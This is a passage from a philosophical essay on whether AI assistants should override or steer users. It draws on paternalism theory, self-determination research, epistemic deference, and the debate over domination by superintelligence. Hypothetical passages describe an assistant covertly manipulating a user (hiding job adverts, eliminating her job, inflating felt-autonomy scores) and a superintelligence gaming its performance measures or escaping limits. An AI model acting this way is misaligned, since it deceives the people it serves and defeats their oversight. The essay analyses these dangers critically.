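A right, by contrast, restricts what the assistant may do to Ana, so a slightly larger benefit doesn't cancel it. The difference is clearest when overriding Ana today would leave her with more money, better health and far more choices at sixty. If autonomy is a good to promote, the assistant has a reason to override her, because she would have more autonomy over her lifetime. But if she has a right to decide, the assistant may tell her about these benefits and must then leave the decision to her. The right need not be absolute, but overriding it takes much more than a net benefit.

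The standard used to correct people's choices also matters. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes correcting people by an outside standard from correcting them by their own deeper or better-informed values. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because most of society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken is using an outside standard. In another example, Mr R., who was paralysed in a riding accident, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He is thinking clearly, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request appeals to Mr R.'s own long-held values.

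Ben-Moshe thinks the second kind of paternalism is easier to justify, and an AI with years of a person's messages would be much better equipped to attempt it than an intern. If autonomy means living by one's own values, overriding Mr R. in this way would also seem to reduce his autonomy less. But when he spoke to his wife, he had not yet experienced paralysis. Mill trusted people's judgments most when they were based on present experience, and by that standard Mr R. knows more now than he did then. The AI would have to decide which of his judgments showed what he really valued, and on Feinberg's view that decision is also Mr R.'s to make.

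Having a right to decide does not give anyone a reason to use their own judgment. Ana could keep that right all her life and still follow her assistant's advice every time, and a defender of the right would have no objection, because nobody would have wronged her. Raz, who also argued that people should sometimes obey an authority, would ask whether she was still the author of her life. Griffin might ask what she had gained in exchange.

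## What psychology has found about felt autonomy

Ana could follow her assistant's advice every time and still feel that she was running her own life. Psychologists who study autonomy usually measure this feeling. Many of them work within self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s on, starting with experiments on why people do puzzles without being paid.

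### Three needs and a scale of motives

Deci and Ryan hold that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, compare them to the needs for food and water, because people suffer when they go unmet. Competence is the feeling of being effective and having chances to use and develop one's abilities. Relatedness is the feeling of being connected to others, caring about them and being cared about in return. Autonomy is the perception that one is the source of one's own behaviour, or is acting in line with one's values and beliefs.

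A person can meet one half of that last definition without meeting the other. If the assistant plans Ana's week around what she cares about and she approves of the plan, she acts in accord with her values even though the plan did not start with her.

Deci and Ryan also place people's motives on a scale from controlled to self-endorsed. Suppose Ana is revising anatomy. At the controlled end, she does it because her assistant won't release her spending money until she finishes. A little further along, she does it because she would be ashamed to fail. Further still, she finds anatomy dull but believes a good physiotherapist has to know it. At the far end, she does it because she enjoys it. The last two motives count as autonomous, so people can feel autonomous while doing something tedious.

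A common way to score this is to double the rating for enjoyment, add the rating for valuing the goal, subtract the rating for guilt or shame, and subtract twice the rating for outside pressure. If Ana rates these motives 3, 5, 2 and 1 out of 5, her score is 6 + 5 − 2 − 2 = 7, on a scale from −12 to 12. People with very different motivation can get the same score. Somebody who is strongly driven by all four motives and rates each a 5 scores 0, and so does somebody who hardly cares and rates each a 1.

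Other questionnaires cover life in general. In one that Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues published in 2015, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" and "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want". Other statements, such as "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations", measure frustration. None of the statements is about whether somebody else arranged the options.

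### Rewards and choices in the laboratory

In Deci's first experiment, in 1971, 24 participants came in three times to solve puzzles by fitting blocks together to match a picture. In the middle of each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, saying they could do whatever they liked, and somebody secretly timed how long they carried on with the puzzles. In the second session, half of the participants got a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, Deci told the group he had paid that the money had run out.

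Between the first and third sessions, the paid group lost interest in the puzzles compared with the unpaid group. Deci proposed that the money had made people feel that something outside them was causing their behaviour. When he later used praise instead of money, participants stayed interested. The payment result was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues, who admire the paper, say it would very likely not be published today.

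*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan, combined 128 studies. Paying people for doing a task, finishing it or doing it well reduced the time they later chose to spend on it by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Ryan and colleagues write that nobody has significantly challenged this analysis. But *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, a rival meta-analysis, concluded that rewards generally do no harm and that rewarding people for dull tasks makes them keener to do them. Both analyses found that a promised payment can reduce people's interest in a task they already enjoy. An assistant that paid Ana to revise anatomy would therefore risk reducing her interest if she loved the subject, but the payment would probably help if she hated it.

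Deci's work was about pressure. *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 studies of choice, in which some people chose part of a task and others did not. Choosing raised motivation by 0.30 standard deviations on average, so the typical person who chose was more motivated than about 62 per cent of those who didn't. The average effect was 0.41 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones. When Patall and colleagues estimated how many disappointing results were missing and corrected for them, the overall average fell to between 0.21 and 0.24.

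Motivation rose most when people chose details that made no difference to what they were learning. These choices raised it by 0.59 standard deviations, against 0.16 for choosing the activity. In one of these studies, children picked features of the fantasy story around a maths exercise. The gap is uncertain, because it disappears under the statistical model that allows for real differences between studies. Even so, it makes it harder to use these experiments to show that people need control over their careers. Most of the studies concerned puzzles, essays and similar tasks, and an assistant could probably produce much of the measured benefit by letting Ana make a trivial choice, such as the colour of her timetable.

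Choice also had no clear effect on how much people learned, and none on motivation when the experimenter gave a separate reward afterwards. But a later classroom study, *The effectiveness and relative importance of choice in the classroom* (Patall, Cooper and Wynn, 2010), found that pupils who chose between two equally hard homework assignments enjoyed their homework more and did better in the unit test.

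Pressure can spoil a choice even when every option stays open. Patall and colleagues describe experiments from 2006 in which people who chose freely then persisted longer at another task, while people whom the experimenter had subtly pushed towards one option did not. This suggests that steering people has a downside when they can sense it. But the experiments relied on the theory that choosing can use up a limited store of willpower, and in 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a different test of that theory and together found almost no effect.

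### The nursing-home study

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, reports an experiment in an American nursing home, where residents had very little choice. The administrator told one group that they were responsible for themselves, let them make some choices and gave each a plant to look after. The administrator told the other group that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants. The first group became more alert and active and reported a greater sense of wellbeing.

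According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 in the first group over about a month and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 in the second. Those figures cover only 45 people, about half of the study's residents. Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer reported that about half as many residents had died in the first group as in the second, which became the study's most famous result.

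The follow-up's result depended on a mistake. A correction published the following year cut the z-score, which measures how far a result lies from what chance would produce, from 3.14 to 1.73. If the treatment had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up in about one in 12 studies, whereas the original figure implied about one in 600. Hall found in *Hotels and houseplants* that over 900 papers cite the follow-up and perhaps three cite the correction.

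Even the corrected figure overstates the evidence, because Langer and Rodin assigned residents to groups by floor, with everyone on the fourth floor in one group and everyone on the second in the other. They had picked floors with similar residents, but a kinder nurse or a sunnier corridor on the fourth floor could have produced the same results. Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, but this goes too far, because a study of 91 people could easily miss a real one. James Coyne, a psychologist and severe critic of Langer's work, says the study would not meet today's standards, but adds that this is true of much research from the 1970s, including his own.

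The experiment also bundled together choices, a plant and a talk about responsibility. If it worked, nobody can tell which part did the work.

### Wellbeing across countries

Surveys provide most of the evidence that felt autonomy goes with a good life. In *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (2018), Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda combined 36 samples, with nearly 13,000 people in total, from the United States and East Asia. The correlation between felt autonomy and wellbeing was about 0.46, and it was not reliably weaker in less individualistic countries. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues found a similar pattern among about a thousand people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. People whose need for autonomy was satisfied reported higher wellbeing even if they had not said they wanted more autonomy.

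A correlation of 0.46 means that differences in felt autonomy account for about a fifth of the differences in wellbeing, which is a lot for a psychological survey. But cheerful people may also feel freer, and a bad month could lower both scores. The same person usually answers both sets of questions, often in one sitting, so a tendency to tick high numbers will raise both scores.

Experiments provide some evidence that feeling autonomous improves mental health. In 2021, Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues combined the results of 73 trials of health programmes based on self-determination theory. The programmes improved mental health slightly, but they usually tried to support all three of the theory's needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness), so the improvement cannot be attributed to autonomy alone.

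The best-known evidence against a universal need to choose comes from Iyengar and Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999). In their first experiment, children aged seven to nine solved anagrams. One group picked the type of puzzle and the colour of marker, an experimenter chose for the second group, and the third group believed that their mothers had chosen. According to *indecision making*, an article on this research, children in the last two groups were actually given whatever the most recent free chooser had picked, so all three groups did the same puzzles.

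In *The art of choosing*, Iyengar describes an experiment in which White American children solved two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose for themselves as when somebody else chose. One girl was embarrassed to hear that the experimenter had consulted her mother. Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen, second best when they chose for themselves, and worst when the experimenter had chosen. A second experiment, with a maths game, found a similar pattern when classmates made the choices.

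These are very large effects from small groups. In the first experiment, white children who chose for themselves spent 2.58 standard deviations more of their free time on the puzzles than those for whom the experimenter chose, which is larger than the height gap between men and women. Each comparison involved about 35 children. Patall and colleagues treated several results as outliers and scaled them down before including them in their average.

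Self-determination theorists reply that the Asian American children were acting willingly. *indecision making* quotes Iyengar's explanation that their preferences and their mothers' wishes "were practically one and the same". If so, the children did not need to choose in order to feel autonomous. But a theorist who infers felt autonomy from high motivation could explain any result this way, so the explanation needs a separate measure of how the children felt. Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam supplied one in *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008). They found that making their own choices mattered less to Hong Kong children when they were close to the adult who chose for them. But children who felt that they were acting willingly were more motivated, however close they were to the adult.

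### Relying on someone willingly

Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomy from independence. The opposite of independence is relying on others, while the opposite of autonomy, in their sense, is feeling controlled. A teenager whose parents make him pay his own way before he is ready is independent but not autonomous. A patient who trusts her surgeon, understands the operation and wants it is autonomous even though she depends on the surgeon.

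Valery Chirkov and colleagues tested the distinction in 2003 with students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked the students why they would follow various customs, some favouring self-reliance and others favouring deference to family or group. In all four countries, students who followed customs because they believed in them reported higher wellbeing than those who did so under pressure, with both kinds of custom.

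This is a good answer to the charge that autonomy matters only to Western individualists. It also means that Ana can score high on autonomy while deferring to her assistant about everything, as long as she does so willingly. Mill would not have been satisfied, because his argument from development applies whether or not people mind deferring.

### Studies of people who use AI

The strongest experiments on AI assistance are in *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (2025). Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four online experiments with about 3,500 people, who did a writing or brainstorming task with or without AI, then a different task alone. Those who had used AI produced better work on the first task but did no better on the second. When they switched to working alone, they felt more in control but also more bored and less motivated.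 Felt control and motivation therefore don't always rise together.

Studies of students have found more positive effects. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), engineering students said that chatbots helped most with their frustration at feeling incompetent, less with feeling autonomous, and least with feeling connected to others. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) summarises comparisons of teaching with and without AI, in which students with AI reported more autonomy and competence. It also cites interviews suggesting that students feel freer because they can choose when, how and at what pace to get help.

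By contrast, some software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) who relied heavily on AI called their work empty, and one called AI a "massive crutch" without which the group could not have progressed. The researchers think these students lacked both autonomy and competence, but they used the theory to interpret the students' accounts and did not measure either need.

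These findings may not conflict. A student can feel free in deciding when to ask a chatbot for help and still feel that the finished program isn't hers. Surveys that cover only use of the tool will miss the second feeling. *Teachers’ basic psychological need satisfactions*, a study of schoolteachers, gives another reason to measure each psychological need separately. Teachers who felt competent with generative AI were more motivated to use it, but feeling autonomous about it made no significant difference. Results are also hard to compare because researchers measure the needs in different ways. *Generative AI and student motivation*, a systematic review, found 17 studies of the basic needs, with measures ranging from established scales to interviews and a scale that one team wrote for itself.

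*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that bears on steering, although felt autonomy was not among its main outcomes. In it, 162 Americans talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some designed a picture of the chatbot beforehand, and for some the chatbot adjusted its style to match theirs without telling them. Participants who had designed a picture felt more rapport with the chatbot. The hidden matching lowered satisfaction by 0.35 standard deviations, and people rated the chatbot that adapted to them as less adaptive than the one that didn't.

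People may not dislike covert adjustment as such. Brandt and Wang suspect that the shifting style made the chatbot seem inconsistent, so a smoother system might avoid the penalty. Designing a picture is also the kind of trivial choice that had strong benefits in Patall's analysis.

### How a managed life would score

If Ana filled in Chen and Vansteenkiste's questionnaire after her ten years of handovers, she would probably score higher than she did when she chose everything herself and was tired most evenings. She doesn't feel forced, because she agreed to every handover. Her days don't feel like a chain of obligations, because the assistant takes care of them. It also knows her well, so its decisions reflect what she really wants.

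Her score would also be the same if the assistant had secretly had her job eliminated to push her into retraining, as long as she never found out. A questionnaire that records only how autonomous people feel can't show whether they govern their own lives or someone else has arranged for them to feel that they do.

Deci and Ryan could object that autonomy in their theory is more than a passing feeling, since they have written that people act autonomously when they would endorse what they are doing on reflection. The second Ana might not endorse her retraining if she knew how it had come about. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that the questionnaire can mismeasure autonomy when people don't know what is influencing them.

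One remedy would be to ask people twice, before and after they learn how they were steered. Suppose Ana scores 4.6 out of 5, and a researcher then shows her all the job adverts her assistant hid and the bad news it held back until the weekend. If her score falls to 2.9, the first score depended on her not knowing. If it is still 4.5, she has seen the steering and accepts it. This check would detect secret manipulation, but not the kind practised by the Controllers in *Brave New World*, who could show most citizens everything and still get their approval.

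Designers would face another problem if they trained an assistant to raise the score. The experiments describe several easy ways to do it, such as offering plenty of choices that change nothing or reminding people that they are free to refuse. *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI agent asked people for help. To meet some participants' need for autonomy, the researchers had the agent stress that helping was completely optional. An assistant could add a similar reminder to every suggestion without giving Ana any more control over her life.

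A low score for felt autonomy is therefore more informative than a high one, which shows only that the user hasn't noticed a problem. If Ana says she feels pressured, her assistant is probably doing something wrong, and its makers should find out what.

Questionnaires about competence ask how capable people feel, so adding them would help less than it might seem. The engineering students felt less incompetent after using a chatbot, whether or not they could have managed without it. Ana would learn more by running one part of her life herself for a month each year. Her answers at the end of that month would be better evidence than her answers before it, because she could compare the month with her usual life.

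## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Even if Ana's assistant judges her interests better than she does, it may have no right to decide for her. The most influential account of when better judgment creates such a right is Joseph Raz's service conception, which holds that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it directs. Raz set it out in *The Morality of Freedom*, where he also defended autonomy.

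### Raz's conditions

Raz gave the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs their reasons and rules for one side. If the loser then treats the ruling as just one more reason to weigh, and decides to ignore it, there was no point in going to arbitration. The ruling has to replace the loser's own weighing of the reasons. Raz called this pre-emption, and thought that directives from any legitimate authority worked the same way.

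An authority must meet three conditions, as Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*. Under the normal justification thesis, trying to follow the authority's directives must help a person act better on the reasons they already have. Under the dependence thesis, the authority must arrive at its directives by trying to weigh those same reasons. The independence condition limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself.

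Ana's choice of home insurance meets all three conditions. The assistant finds better policies than she does, it compares them on the things she cares about, and she gains almost nothing from making the choice herself. If it tells her which policy to buy, she should buy it without spending four hours checking.

Ana's career is a harder case. An assistant that aims only at her good may fail the dependence thesis, because some of her reasons concern other people. If she would relieve a great deal of pain as a physiotherapist, that is a reason to retrain even if her own life would go slightly worse. So an expert on Ana's welfare may not be an expert on what she ought to do. The assistant's makers could fix this by having it weigh all her reasons, including those that concern her future patients.

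Suppose they do, and the assistant keeps improving. While it was mediocre, it had little authority under the normal justification thesis, because Ana would have done worse by following it on most matters. Each improvement weakens that limit. Once the assistant judges better than she does about nearly everything, only the independence condition prevents it from having authority over her whole life.

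Raz included that condition mainly because autonomy's value gives people a reason to make some decisions themselves, but he thought other reasons could outweigh it. In a made-up example, choosing her own career adds 10 points to Ana's life on a scale from 0 to 100. She should decide for herself if the assistant's choice would otherwise be 5 points better than hers, but the condition no longer protects her if it would be 30 points better.

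Somebody also has to judge which matters the independence condition covers. If the assistant is better at that too, it will set the limits of its own authority. Raz (2006) helps a little by adding, in *The Problem of Authority*, a requirement that people be able to find out that an authority is legitimate by making as much inquiry as the matter deserves. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can find this out. Evidence that they do better by obeying may give them a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate without showing that it is.

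It is also unclear whether Ana has to believe in the assistant's authority before it has any. Kirby finds support in Raz's work for both answers. If she must believe in it, her own judgment still directs her when she obeys, as Raz claimed, but the assistant has no authority over her while she sincerely doubts it, however good its judgment is. If she need not believe in it, the assistant can have authority over her even when she rejects it. This fits Raz's view that a government may promote good lives among citizens with mistaken ideas about what is good, but it gives up his claim that obedience preserves self-reliance. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose. The choice matters most in the hard case, where Ana understands the advice and still wants to go, because her reason may be that she doesn't trust the assistant's judgment about whether she should.

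Even a legitimate directive would only give Ana a duty to stay in her job. Raz distinguished having authority from having the power to enforce it, so it would take a further argument to justify the assistant withdrawing her application.

### Replacing one's own reasons for a belief

Most of what an assistant tells Ana is information, such as how likely she is to finish the course, rather than instruction. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's theory to cases like this. If Ana conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the assistant believes than by working it out herself, its view should replace her own reasons rather than be added to them. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that deferring in this way is part of intellectual autonomy, because people who govern their own beliefs responsibly will notice when somebody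 else is better placed to judge. Baril, in a review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority*, reports that even thermometers and GPS systems qualify as authorities.

The main argument for replacing one's own reasons with an adviser's verdict appeals to track records. Suppose Ana and her AI assistant each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The assistant gets 80 right and Ana gets 60. They disagree on 40 questions, and the assistant is right on 30 of those. If Ana always accepts its answer, she will be right 80 times. If she overrules it in the 20 disagreements where she feels surest, and is right in 8 of them, she will be right only 76 times. Giving her own view some weight raises her score only if she can pick out disagreements where she is right more than half the time.

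Christoph Jäger objects, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), that pre-emption goes wrong when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose Ana thinks she would struggle with anatomy because she has always been bad at memorising, and the assistant thinks so for the same reason. Under pre-emption, she should drop her own reason and believe it only because the assistant does. If she later found out the assistant was unreliable, she would have no reason left for a belief she had originally held on good grounds.

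Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI worsens the problems with deference. An AI's success may lead people to assume that it has considered whatever they know, when it hasn't. The AI may also choose much of what they read, which makes its errors harder to spot. A doctor who drops her own reasoning to accept an AI's unexplained diagnosis loses her grounds for the belief without gaining new ones. This last complaint applies less to chat assistants, which readily give reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

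Lange proposes that people treat an AI's output as one reason to weigh together with their own. In practice, he says, they should defer to a system with a proven record unless one of four things is true:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable. An assistant with an excellent record on pensions may have none on careers.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
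- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

Because these exceptions are so narrow, Lange's view is closer to pre-emption than it first sounds. When none applies, the user accepts the answer. But allowing the exceptions can give better results than always deferring. If Ana overruled her assistant only in the five disagreements where she knew something it didn't, and was right in four of them, she would be right 83 times out of 100 instead of 80. Lange also hopes that looking for exceptions will help people keep their skills. He thought few systems in 2025 had earned this kind of trust, although some that read medical scans came close.

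### A judge that already knows what Ana knows

Lange's fourth exception depends on the user knowing something that the AI does not. Ana's assistant has read her messages for years. If it has missed something, such as a conversation with a physiotherapist on a train, she can tell it and ask again, as Lange himself suggests, and it will then have that information too.

Suppose the assistant then puts her chance of finishing the course at 60 per cent, having already allowed for the two evening courses she dropped. If Ana lowers this to 50 per cent because she dropped two courses, she counts the same evidence twice. If the assistant has allowed correctly for everything she knows, then

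P(she finishes | its estimate and her evidence) = P(she finishes | its estimate).

Once she has the adviser's estimate, her own evidence should not change her mind. She can still follow Lange's advice and weigh all the reasons, but her own will have no weight, so she will reach the same conclusion as someone who follows Zagzebski. This does not refute Lange's view, but it no longer disagrees with pre-emption about what to believe.

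This also removes one of his reasons for keeping people involved. He argues that users should stay alert because they may catch something the AI overlooked. If they never catch anything, staying alert won't make their beliefs more accurate. They might still want to stay in practice for the reasons Mill gave, or in case the system breaks down.

Lange's other three exceptions remain useful because Ana can't directly observe that her assistant is this good. She can see that it has her messages, but not whether it has understood them. She can look for repeated mistakes, or ask a system from another company. But if both companies trained their systems on similar data, the two systems might make the same errors, so their agreement would be only weak support.

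Baril gives a reason for Ana to keep thinking for herself that does not depend on accuracy. Some people may live better if they work out their most important beliefs, especially moral and religious ones, for themselves, because understanding one's reasons for them is part of living well. Ana would lose very little by accepting on authority that she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing. But if she also accepted on authority that being useful was worth less than she thought, she would be letting the assistant tell her what to care about when she did not understand why.

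### Experts and bosses

A person could believe everything an AI assistant told her about her career and still not have decided what to do. The political philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing best does not give someone the right to give orders, and he called the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that even if a system demonstrably made better decisions than people, its right to make them would still need a separate justification.

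Suppose Ana's neighbour is a retired accountant who would do her tax return much better than she can. Ignoring his advice would be foolish, but it wouldn't wrong him, and he has no right to fill in the form against her will. Yet Raz's conditions all seem to hold, since her reasons favour a correct return and she gains little from working it out for herself. A defender of Raz could reply that the neighbour's authority amounts only to his word replacing her own view of the tax rules. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the neighbour's authority more like very good advice than a right to rule.

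Governments, unlike Ana's neighbour, can also argue that people need common rules about things like which side of the road to drive on, and that somebody has to make them. This argument might give an assistant some authority over traffic, but it gives none over whether Ana becomes a physiotherapist, because other people don't need a common rule about her career.

Courts already have to separate expertise from authority. Rost describes *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. The program could inform a sentence but not determine it, and judges had to be warned about its limitations. Later research found COMPAS no more accurate than untrained volunteers with very little information, so limiting its role sacrificed little, and the case was a weak test of the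 principle. Rost thinks such a program remains an adviser only while judges can reach an independent view. If a much better program proved right nearly every time a judge departed from it, many judges would probably start signing whatever it recommended, and the program would be deciding sentences without any change in the law.

### Whether people could check its record

Raz did not require people to understand an authority's reasoning, because they could look at its results instead. Rost argues that this works only if the authority's abilities are not too far above theirs. Central banks know more about interest rates than legislators do, but legislators can compare inflation with the target, question the governor and appoint a new one. These checks are fairly independent, so legislators may still be able to hold a bank to account for its results even if it explains itself badly. If an AI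 system is far more capable than its overseers, Rost expects all the checks to weaken together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to tell whether the system is doing well.

Rost gives several reasons why results would be hard to judge. The system's actions could affect so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could predict how people planned to measure its performance and adjust those measures in its favour. Only the system might be able to tell whether the measures captured what people cared about. If the assistant ran Ana's life for ten years and she was content, she could not compare those years with the ones she would otherwise have had, and the assistant would have influenced what she was content with.

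This argument is weaker where people agree on what counts as success. People can see that a chess program beats the world champion even if they don't understand its moves. A company could also test career advice by giving it to a random half of 10,000 willing users who faced similar choices, then comparing the two groups five years later. The company would learn whether its advice helped on average, though no user would learn how their own life would have gone otherwise. But the company would still need a measure of how well people's lives were going, and, as with felt autonomy, an AI might raise the score without improving the lives. The argument is therefore strongest for judgments about what makes a life good, the ones Ana needs most.

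### Living under a kind master

The argument so far has been about whether the assistant should decide, but the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people can lose their freedom even if nobody ever makes a decision for them. A slave whose master is so kind that he never gives an order can do whatever he likes, but only because his master happens to allow it. On Pettit's republican theory, the slave is unfree because his master dominates him. One person dominates another if they can interfere in some of the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing forces them to respect the other's interests and opinions.

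Pettit accepts some interference. A law against drunk driving restricts Ana, but it need not dominate her if she and other citizens can challenge it and remove the people who made it. The kind master dominates his slave without interfering, because the slave can't stop him if he changes his mind.

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) helps to show who would dominate Ana. Lazar thinks an AI system very likely has power over people if it can affect them substantially, could have acted differently, and is not under another agent's effective control. If a company can change the assistant whenever it likes, the company holds much of the power, and Ana is not protected from unfriendly owners even if the assistant is friendly. Lazar would also ask how strongly the system can affect her, how much of her life it covers, and how many other people are in the same position. A system that slightly influenced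 every voter would have little power over any one of them, but it could decide a close election.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers concluded that they needed to make such machines friendly. Sparrow replies that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet, and that people at a machine's mercy are not free, however well it treats them. They would also have a reason to please it, as dogs try to please the people who feed them.

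Sparrow compares an AI that interferes only for people's good to a benevolent dictator. People would be free under it only if they could resist its power. He then considers an AI that carries out whatever people decide after debating among themselves. This is better, but a government that listens to its citizens leaves them free only if they can also stop it when they aren't convinced. Sparrow accepts the claim, made by other writers on superintelligence, that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit it.

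Sparrow's hardest case is an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits, but maintains that people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that *could not* act against them would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and warns that making an AI's motives permanent would make any mistakes in them permanent too. He concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all, although he allows that becoming its pets might be worth it in some circumstances.

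### Limits, dismissal and unused power

If people can limit an AI, Sparrow's argument loses its main premise. Suppose Ana's bank refuses any payment above £200 unless she approves it in person. Her assistant may be much cleverer than her, but it can't drain her account, and this protection doesn't depend on its goodwill. Rost describes a larger version in which a superintelligence has authority over one specified area, human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rome appointed dictators on somewhat similar terms, for at most six months.

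Other powerful Romans could make life difficult for a dictator who refused to leave, but people might have no such power over a superintelligence. Rost therefore thinks that better institutions might limit what it was in charge of, but would not end domination if the gap in ability were permanent. Several superintelligent systems might restrain one another, as long as they didn't cooperate against the people they were supposed to protect. Much of the disagreement is about whether people could build limits that a superintelligence couldn't escape. If they could, it would not dominate them in the areas those limits protected.

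A power to dismiss the system has one advantage over checking its record, which is that the user doesn't have to prove a mistake. Ana can cancel her assistant without giving a reason, just as she can leave her dentist. She may sometimes dismiss a good adviser, but she doesn't need to outthink it to leave. However, a cancel button would do little for her freedom if she had already handed over forty areas of her life, or if the assistant could always talk her out of leaving. A society would also need a way to run its hospitals and power stations after switching the system off.

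A more basic objection to Pettit is that unused power harms no one. On the rival view of freedom, called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. Ana's life goes exactly the same whether a superintelligence cannot interfere or merely never does. Critics add that almost everyone is at somebody's mercy. Any three of Ana's neighbours could overpower her if they agreed to, yet nobody thinks she is their slave. A republican can answer that the neighbours would have to organise themselves and would then face the police, while a superintelligence that nobody could restrain would face neither obstacle.

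The objection also depends on the power staying unused. If a kind superintelligence had a one in 1,000 chance each year of turning against people, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 per cent. Someone who cares only about welfare could think that far too high, and so have good reason to want limits even if they reject everything Pettit says about freedom.

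If the risk were zero, that reason would disappear and only the complaint about status would remain. That complaint seems weaker to me than Sparrow suggests, but it has some force.

 An adult whose parents could cancel their bank card at any moment, but never would, might still want a card in their own name.

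## Welfare or autonomy as the aim of a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If nobody could restrain or dismiss one, Ana's life under it would depend mainly on the aim its makers had given it. A system that aimed only at her welfare would stop her from retraining whenever staying was better for her overall, while one that aimed only at her autonomy would give her its opinion and then let her go. Most people who have proposed aims for such a system wanted it to give some weight to both.

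### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him, and calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition." A helper could serve Fred's volition by telling him about box B, handing him box B instead, or destroying box A with a flamethrower. The helper could also secretly move the diamond into box A, so that Fred got what he asked for and never learned that he had been wrong.

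A person's volition becomes harder to work out the further it is extrapolated beyond simple facts. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it. If Ana's college has lost its licence, the conclusion that she doesn't want to pay the deposit is a short-distance extrapolation. She would accept a medium-distance extrapolation only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to her.

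Yudkowsky thought human helpers should depart from Fred's stated wishes only when Fred would readily agree once they explained why, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. But Yudkowsky held machines to a different standard. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred told it to stop talking and obey, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and the genie shooting Fred.

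Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start by acting on the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. The system would also need much more agreement to push people towards something than to stop something. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, Yudkowsky thought this might justify protecting the world's cheesecakes, but not encouraging anyone to eat more of them.

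Such a system would probably leave Ana alone. Yudkowsky expected humanity's volition to choose a few background rules, comparable to laws of nature, rather than manage individual lives. He also guessed that the system would hurt people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning. If people settled every question by asking the system what they would want, they would have no views of their own left for it to extrapolate. So Ana might not get the advice that her present assistant gives her.

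Yudkowsky worried about machines like Williamson's humanoids, which keep people safe but ignore their liberty. He thought any short list of principles would produce something similar, because people have hundreds of drives and an AI that served only ten of them would override the rest. Extrapolating what people want should capture their wish for freedom even if no programmer remembered to include it.

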